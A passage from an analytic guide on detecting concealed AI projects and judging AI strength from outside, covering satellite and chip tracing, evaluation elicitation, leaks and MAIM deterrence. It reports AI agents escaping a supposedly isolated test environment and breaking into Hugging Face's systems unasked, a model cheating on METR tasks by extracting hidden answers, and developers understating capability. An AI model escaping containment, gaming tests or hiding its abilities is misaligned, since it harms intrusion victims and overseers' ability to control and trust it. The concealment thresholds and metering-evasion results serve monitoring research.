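To estimate how long the capability will remain useful, the analyst should add the countermeasure time after first use or disclosure. If leaders have just watched the weapon work, the analyst should first subtract any acceptance delay from the countermeasure time, because they are unlikely to keep doubting that the weapon exists.

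## Step six: finding a concealed AI project

The analyst should first ask whether outsiders can find the AI project. A project to train a leading model is as easy to spot as the missile silos in step three, but a small project, or one still testing ideas, is harder to detect, more like the software exploit.

### What a large AI project needs

Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, until it performs well on examples. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the work among many thousands of chips, which calculate, compare results and begin again about once a second. Chips compare results fastest over short links, so developers put most of them in one building or a few. Almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the owner has to remove with chillers or cooling towers.

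Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a public database of leading AI data centres in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million in 2026. A site that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes and typically costs around $30 billion.

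AI chips come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines China is trying to copy. Specialist staff are also scarce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to leading AI development, though the count could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who qualifies.

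Each of these needs leaves a signature, but a rival can observe only part of it without help.

| Signature | What a rival can collect alone | What needs someone's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Estimates from sales, customs and company records | Counts by inspectors, chips that report their location |
| Buildings and cooling | Satellite images | Visits inside |
| Electricity | Images of substations and generators | Utility records, meters inside the site |
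| Purchases and permits | Public filings, financial intelligence | Full company accounts |
| Specialist staff | Publications, hiring, agents, defectors | Formal interviews |

### The 10-megawatt threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small an AI facility must be for outsiders to be unable to find it. Detection by satellite depends mainly on the facility's cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, it resembles the air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

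The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide, with sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Requires | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nobody's consent | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to the airspace | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from the utility | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |

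They rate all three methods as partly effective at finding a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at finding one of 10,000 or fewer. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Electricity use is a less specific clue than cooling because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Even a confirmed data centre may have nothing to do with AI. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to non-AI work, according to a figure cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

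The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one small open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program for recognising data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The program's true limit could therefore lie anywhere between about 3 and 10 megawatts. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, because a program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Intelligence agencies, with sharper images and other sources, may do better.

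Four of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a limit of 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, depending on the agreement. With chips running at 40% of their peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^27. A site ten times larger would reach 10^27 in about five months. Whether the satellite threshold is low enough therefore depends heavily on which of these runs the analyst is worried about.

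The threshold also becomes less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these trends would cut the electricity needed to match a particular model almost fivefold every year. A model that needs a 100-megawatt site to train today would need a 10-megawatt site in about a year and a half. Neither trend is certain to continue, and developers of the newest models will probably keep using the largest sites they can get. But outsiders could quite possibly see the first project that reaches some capability and miss the second.

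A threshold for one building also doesn't apply to a whole project, because developers can split training across several data centres. Google has already done this with some of its Gemini models, so the analyst should estimate the project's total computing power as well as the size of its largest site.

### Tracing the chips

Tracing chips through company accounts can be easier than finding buildings from above. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which cover 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15%.

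The tracing relies mostly on documents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* starts from total sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then divides them among owners using financial disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Of the 4.5 million chips left over, about 1.1 million went to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the number of chips at the largest hidden site.

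I think this bound is too reassuring if the secret belongs to a government with large technology companies at home. Such a government might not need untraced chips, because it could use some that already appear in a company's accounts. Assuming every located chip also had a known owner, about 12.7 million chips had a known owner but no publicly identified building. Ownership also does not show who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most leading developers do not own the chips they train on. The bound is more useful against a buyer who has to obtain chips secretly.

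The 15% is also out of date. It matches Epoch AI's coverage in November 2025, when the database held 13 large American sites. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the figure at 46% in early December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Such a large increase in about a year suggests that many of the missing chips were in places nobody had looked, rather than hidden.

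### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

Epoch AI usually begins with a lead from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. If the lead names only a town or county, Epoch's researchers search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and then buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Eveleth found the Yumen silos in much the same way.

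Cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when crews clear the land and put up buildings. Epoch AI buys sharper images, in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to count the fans on each cooling unit.

Analysts can estimate a site's computing power from its cooling fans. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, which is roughly how much electricity the site can use. Dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment, gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts.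 The water flow in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

Local permits provide many of these checks. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147. It thinks its estimates of the power supply for computing, in megawatts, are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Its errors can be much larger when it misidentifies equipment. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

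China is a harder test because fewer documents are available. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists one of the site's buildings as operational in August 2026, partly because coloured streaks in an image showed that some cooling fans were turning. The site falls within the range where Koopmanschap and Barten say concealment is possible, but Huawei had disclosed information about it, so finding it is weak evidence about the chance of finding a secret one.

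The same problem affects most of the database, because its sites are mainly American and many belong to companies that announced them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, individual sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, so the database provides little evidence about detection near the 10-megawatt threshold. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss data centres too obscure to appear in any news report or existing database, and that smaller ones could add up to a lot of computing power. Permits may be missing or out of date. Some buildings, including a standard Amazon design that can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling equipment in view. Even with a perfect estimate of a site's size, Epoch AI often can't tell which developer uses it or how much of it that developer uses. The strength of the models inside is even harder to determine.

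Other groups would have trouble checking some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images. A rival model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

### What a rival can learn alone

Much of the research on finding AI projects concerns international agreements that would require states to open their data centres to some form of checking. An adversary looking for a concealed project has no right to such access, so an analyst needs to work out which of the feasibility judgments in this research depend on it before using them.

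In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say they think a state can learn the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and electricity by itself, and that its intelligence services can help to expose undeclared sites. But it can't reliably learn the details of what the chips are computing without the rival's cooperation. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Measuring equipment outside the chips might take only months to develop and install, but new features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace enough of the old chips.

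Those forecasts are deliberately cautious. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that agreements may have to cover secret military and intelligence uses of AI. But they acknowledge that the forecasts depend on political will, because the cooperative methods will work only if the governments concerned agree to them.

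Scher and Thiergart think a state that already has the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, which would draw about 6 megawatts. This is consistent with the 10-megawatt threshold, though they reached their estimate by a different argument. They would track chips from the factory instead of concentrating on buildings, because fewer than 20 plants are needed to make the chips. Physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, whereas most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research. But tracking new chips would not find those already delivered, and a rival acting alone would have to rely on whatever sales and customs records it could obtain.

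The proposals give less attention to finding undeclared sites than to watching declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of the proposals. Six include satellites, five include protection for whistleblowers, and two include no method of finding hidden sites. A 2025 proposal by Mauricio Baker and colleagues would use satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and human sources to search for hidden sites, and inspectors, cameras and measuring equipment to monitor known ones.

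Power metering shows why consent matters. During training, a data centre's electricity use rises and falls about once a second as it repeatedly calculates and compares results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. At that rate, a meter would raise about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would need a stricter test over a longer period. With a full day of readings and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the method still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective evasion tested.

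These results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger the alarm. A more basic limitation is that somebody has to install the meter, so it can reveal what a known site is doing but can't find an unknown one. A state hiding a project also has no reason to allow the installation.

People are the best source of evidence about projects too small to see. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether states are obeying a ban on certain AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. He ranks whistleblowers first, followed by ordinary intelligence work. He notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that early research may need very few chips. In a study he cites, developers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the new techniques behind two leading models.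 Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. An adversary might still notice that certain researchers had changed jobs or stopped publishing, as Flerov did with nuclear physicists in 1942.

### How soon a large site would be noticed

The sites that Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Somebody could notice a secret site of this size well before it opened, but only after there was enough to distinguish it from other building work. The following estimate rests on five assumptions:

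- Construction takes 24 months.
- Cooling units, generators or a substation become recognisable after 12 months.
- The adversary searches the area every six months, with no other leads.
- Each search has the same chance of recognising the site, whatever earlier searches found.
- That chance is 70% for a site that looks like known data centres and 30% for one whose owner has tried to hide it.

Only the first has much support in Epoch AI's data. The others are judgments, and an analyst who knows how often a particular service searches should replace them.

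| Chance per search | Noticed before opening | Noticed within a year of opening | Median time from start of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 99% | About 16 months |
| 30% | 51% | 76% | About 24 months |
| Equally likely to be 70% or 30% | 71% | 88% | About 18 months |

The adversary typically notices the site about eight months before it opens in the first case, and at about the time it opens in the second. These figures seem plausible because the public took at most 15 months to find the Yumen silos, but silos differ from data centres, and nobody has a comparable record of secret AI sites.

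Faster construction leaves less time to search. If the owner finishes in 12 months, as xAI planned for Colossus 2, and the telltale equipment appears halfway through, the adversary can search only once before the site opens. The chance that it notices the project in time falls to 70% for the familiar site and 30% for the hidden one.

The fourth assumption probably makes the estimate too optimistic about the adversary's search. If analysts miss a site because it does not look like anything they know, they may well miss it again six months later. The third assumption makes the estimate too pessimistic, because a project of this size has to buy chips and electrical equipment and hire people long before it opens, and a single report from a supplier could direct the next search to the right county.

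For a site below about 10 megawatts, instead of using the table, the analyst should start from the lowest rate for foreign collection in step three, 0.05 a year, and add a rate for leaks based on how many people understand the project.

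## Step seven: judging an AI system's strength from outside

An adversary that has found a data centre and estimated its chips still has to work out how strong its models are. Computing capacity is only a loose guide, because algorithms keep improving. If they need a third as much computing each year for the same result, the rate mentioned in step six, a developer whose unpublished methods are a year ahead can get from 100,000 chips what a rival would expect from 300,000. That threefold error is much larger than the error in Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power, which are usually within a factor of 1.4.

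Even a model's size reveals little about its strength. In July 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers could use, and a research model that it kept to itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the research model Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) had called the same model "even more capable". An outsider who knew only the exact size of both would have wrongly judged them equally capable.

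Internal Model 1 is an example of internal deployment, a developer's own use of an AI model it has not released. Developers test new models this way for weeks or months and also use them for their own coding and research. Some are never released. A developer's best model is therefore at least as strong as the best one outsiders can try, and a rival most wants to know how much stronger it is.

### One model, two scores

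Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out an AI model's best performance. A test score depends on both the model and its elicitation, and a small change in elicitation can greatly change the score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A model must explore each game, infer the goal and reach it, and its score depends partly on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games first, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives two main results for the model, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026: on games outside the public set, it scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

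The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter set-up used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the record when it grew long. Testers also chose how much reasoning the model did before each move.

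| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All twelve figures are valid measurements of one model, and they range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Spending doesn't explain the gap, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. ARC Prize says the two set-ups answer different questions. The Standard one is fairer for comparing developers, but an adversary worried about what OpenAI could do with Astra should look at the higher figure, since OpenAI would use its own software.

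Neither figure is much evidence of military strength. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize notes that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

OpenAI had also been "puzzled" by a result on the same test, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Its staff looked at the attempts and found that the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

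### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measured Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which Sol cheated. METR (2026) found that Sol often cheated on the software tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same way.

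| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

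METR still concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research. But those scores came from OpenAI. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A rival government would have had only the published figures.

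### What the developer does not know

A spy who read everything a developer had written about its model would still share the developer's uncertainty about it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A spy who copied OpenAI's files in July would not have found that conclusion. Critical, the top level on OpenAI's scale, means that a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

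Anthropic, another leading American developer, was similarly frank about its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, a long technical report published on 7 April 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had found oversights late in its testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Mythos had also reached the top of many tests that give a clear score, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on what its staff reported. Those reports could overstate the model's abilities. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own, but the claims did not hold up when the company looked more closely.

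A developer, though, usually knows roughly how capable its new model is before anyone else does. Early signs during Mythos's training were strong enough that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a model widely. Developers are much less sure of a model's exact capability and of what it could do with better tools.

A model can become more useful without further training if someone finds a better set-up for it, so some uncertainty about its strength always remains. A rival that judged a model correctly in the spring could be wrong about it by the summer, which rarely happens with a missile.

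### Leaks and espionage

On 26 March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that Mythos existed. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, including a draft announcement. In the draft, the company named the model, said its training was complete, and described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software, and confirmed the same day that it was testing its most capable model yet. Five days later, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a second accidental leak.

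The draft showed that the model existed, but it was weaker evidence of the model's strength because Anthropic had written it to advertise a product launch. The confirmation added little evidence of strength, since it came from the same company. The files included an untidy mix of unused banners, old logos and a document about an employee's parental leave, so Anthropic is unlikely to have planted them, though a rival's analysts might have wondered whether it had.

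Espionage could in principle do better. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that security at most leading laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can get their information. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), agrees about the American laboratories but expects Chinese ones to be much harder to penetrate, because the state watches its citizens more closely and has strong ties to the leading firms. If he is right, analysts should assume a higher rate of foreign collection for American secrets than for Chinese ones.

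A spy would learn most by stealing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and then running and testing the model at leisure. But without the developer's software, the copy might perform more like Astra in the Standard set-up than in the Provider Adapter, so the spy could still underestimate the model's strength.

### Tests, early access and published results

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can test it, including a rival's intelligence service. Several leading Chinese companies also publish their models' weights. But the released version may be weaker than the one the developer uses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest cyber tools, so a rival testing the public version would probably underrate the ability it cared about most.

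Some governments can test models before release. Anthropic gave Mythos to several outside groups, including government organisations, and OpenAI has given models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart. This access helps the owner's government and its allies far more than an adversary. Even with this access, AISI could not properly check the safeguards in the final version of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, so the public had to rely on the company's word, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

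Outsiders can trust some published results much more than others. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems and published the proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) adds that each proof cost about $2,000 in computing, by the company's account. A mathematician in any country can check a proof without access to the model, which makes it much harder to fake than a test score. But outsiders can't check the cost, how much people helped, or how many other problems the model failed to solve.

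### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an unreleased model revealed its strength by breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking exercises in what it believed was an isolated environment. Many copies of the models, working as agents, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the exercises, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

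| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | OpenAI's agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 | OpenAI announces publicly that its models were responsible |

The public learned whose models had carried out the attack five days after Hugging Face disclosed it and ten days after the first break-in, but what the attackers could do became clear sooner. By 16 July, Hugging Face had used AI models of its own to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system had run the whole operation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions two possible sources, a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one, but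 the main model was neither. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still describing an "AI agent framework".

OpenAI did not know either. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure whether OpenAI was among those affected. Four days later it asked for help cancelling stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that meant. Wohlstetter found the same problem in Washington before Pearl Harbor, where one office held a clue that another needed.

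An act of this kind is strong evidence of a model's capability because a generous scoring rule can't explain it. It establishes a minimum for what the model can do against a real defender, but only under similar conditions. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, shared their discoveries and used very large amounts of computing, so a single copy on an ordinary budget might not have been able to do the same.

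The five days are a poor guide to how soon a rival would identify the owner of such a model, because the answer came from OpenAI itself. A state hiding a military project would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the victim might then have spent months on the wrong two suspects. Discovery could also have had graver consequences, since Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Accidents of this kind belong in the estimate's rate for leaks. They resemble the stray V-2 whose wreckage in Sweden helped the British work out the size of its warhead, except that an AI model can get out while its developer believes it is still contained.

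### When three models became known

The public might never have learned of Internal Model 1 without the attack. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype that it had never planned to release and had since deactivated. The table compares Internal Model 1 with Mythos and Astra.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | First public report | Outside testing or review |
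|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use begins) | 26 March | Under way by 26 March |
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | May or June 2026 (training) | 21 July | Review of its behaviour published 26 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public | About 2 August | Results published in early September |

Mythos stayed secret for 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using it, and the company described it in detail after 42 days. Internal Model 1 was in use by 8 July, so it stayed secret for at least 13 days. The period is nearly 12 weeks if counted from the earliest possible start of training. OpenAI has not published a starting date for Astra. The company first mentioned the model in a Sunday blog post, probably on 2 August, and began giving it to selected organisations on 3 September.

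"First tested by outsiders" means little unless we know who the outsiders were. Early customers were already trying Mythos when the press heard of it, but they were Anthropic's partners and presumably could not publish what they found. For Internal Model 1, METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, examined how the agents behaved during the attack, but that is no substitute for testing how strong the model was.

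These secrets lasted weeks or a few months, far less than the six or seven years of the historical sample. The comparison overstates how quickly an adversary would uncover a secret. Anthropic was already preparing an announcement when its files leaked, and OpenAI chose to announce Astra. Both companies need customers, and neither was trying to hide a model for years. The dates also start when a model entered use or training, although some of the ideas behind it must be older. These cases show how quickly a commercial developer's secrets come out, but they give only a lower limit on how long a government could keep a secret if it wanted to.

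### DeepSeek R1, a surprise in plain sight

A capability can surprise a government even when its owner has hidden very little. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its R1 model in November 2024. In late December it published a technical report on V3, the model it developed R1 from, describing the method and how many hours its chips had run. The full R1 followed on 20 January 2025, free to download. American technology shares did not fall sharply until a week later, when Nvidia lost about 17% in a day.

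Arnold quotes an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations, along with many leading AI developers, said they had been surprised. The article inferred that American intelligence had not gone beyond initial research and so had given no warning. That may be right, but Betts would point out that officials who ignored a warning also tend to report surprise afterwards.

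Acceptance took almost ten weeks from the November preview and about one month from the December report. Both delays are close to the two-month median in step four, although this time nobody had to protect a source or interpret a blurred photograph. The evidence was public and fairly precise, but officials probably discounted it because many of them believed that American export controls on chips were holding Chinese developers well back.

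Arnold uses R1 to argue that computing power is a poor measure of progress, since DeepSeek's developers credited better algorithms and needed much less equipment than their American rivals. The case only partly supports him. The widely repeated cost of about $5.6 million covered the final training run of V3 and left out earlier research, failed experiments and chip purchases. An analyst who compared that figure with an American company's whole budget would have overstated DeepSeek's efficiency.

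### Whether rivals can see enough to deter each other

Early in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. It would do so by cyberattack or, if necessary, by missile. Because each side knows this, the threat could deter both. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Its main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without people.

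Deterrence of this kind works only if a rival can identify such a project in time. Arnold doubts that it can, and not only because computing power is a weak measure. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and the work may be spread over a dozen or more laboratories with several sites each. The spying that each side needs for reassurance could also help it steal the other's methods and speed up the race. He worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and attack a project that did not exist, or that it might miss a new type of model altogether.

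*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the more basic problem that a red line has to be something the other side can monitor, yet even developers can't predict what their next model will do. AI systems also take over research gradually, so there is no single day when they cross the line. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see without those inspections. The paper proposes moving the red line back to activities that are easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

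In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that visibility is poor. They argue that this is a danger of any race to superintelligence and not a fault of MAIM, which would at least encourage rivals to talk, signal and inspect. They also think that a threat can deter without a precise red line, and cite American hints that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. On speed, they note that most projections give months to years for recursion to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. (Arnold's article and the reply both appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.)

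The reply is a fair defence of the proposal, but it concedes the point that matters for estimating surprise. The remaining dispute is mostly about timing, and the survival formula can show how much timing matters. The table gives the chance that a rival identifies the project early enough, assuming its leaders need two months to accept the evidence and act, the median delay from step four. It uses two rates of identification. The lower is the rate for a conspicuous building, and the higher, 3 a year, is an invented figure for a laboratory with very poor security.

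| Time from recursion to superintelligence | Rate of 0.45 a year | Rate of 3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 14% | 63% |
| 2 years | 56% | Over 99% |

If the process takes weeks, as some of MAIM's critics think possible, no realistic amount of spying helps, because the leaders would hesitate for at least that long. If it takes two years and laboratories stay as insecure as Hendrycks and Khoja describe, a rival would almost certainly learn of it. Between those extremes, the outcome depends on the laboratories' security. A developer that fears sabotage has an obvious reason to improve that security, so the higher rate is likely to fall when a rival most needs it.

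### Exaggeration and bluff

An owner may also want its AI to look stronger than it is. A company can gain customers and investors this way, and a state may hope to deter an enemy or discourage a competitor. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it launched Astra. ARC Prize, whose test produced one of the launch's most striking numbers, called the model a major step but declined to call it AGI.

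The launch also shows how an accurate number can mislead. OpenAI gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and many readers compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the two figures came from different set-ups, and that TNW's own first report made the same comparison. In the Standard set-up, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times as high. Using the 99.9% figure instead makes Astra's score look almost thirteen times as high. An analyst who tracked a rival's progress through headlines would have overestimated the jump by more than half.

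The same spread of scores lets an owner understate its system's strength. OpenAI could truthfully have published 17.5% for Astra. Arnold expects that a state that fears sabotage would put out false information to appear further behind, and a company that wants to avoid regulation might be tempted too. The company could appear weaker without faking anything, by testing its model in a poor set-up, releasing a weaker one, and keeping the best for internal deployment. Germany hid its air force while it was weak and later exaggerated it by painting transport aircraft as bombers. An AI developer could do either with far less effort.

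Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change an analyst's estimate of the chance that a developer has a leading model. Suppose that 90% of developers with a leading model claim a record, but so do 60% of those without one. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and raises an estimate of 10% to about 14%. Now suppose that independent testers confirm the result on tasks the developer has never seen, and that this happens for 90% of leading models but only 5% of others. The ratio is then 18, and the same 10% estimate rises to 67%. These percentages are invented, but a developer's own score probably moves an estimate least, and a checkable proof or a real intrusion most.

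Silence also needs careful interpretation, because a developer that stops publishing its scores may be hiding either a strong model or an embarrassing one. Flerov interpreted the silence of the physics journals correctly in 1942, but he had a good idea of what the missing papers would have been about.

### Setting a range for strength

For an AI system, the analyst should estimate a range of strength instead of a single level. Four questions help to fix it:

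- What is the most demanding thing that outsiders have confirmed the owner's models can do? This sets the minimum.
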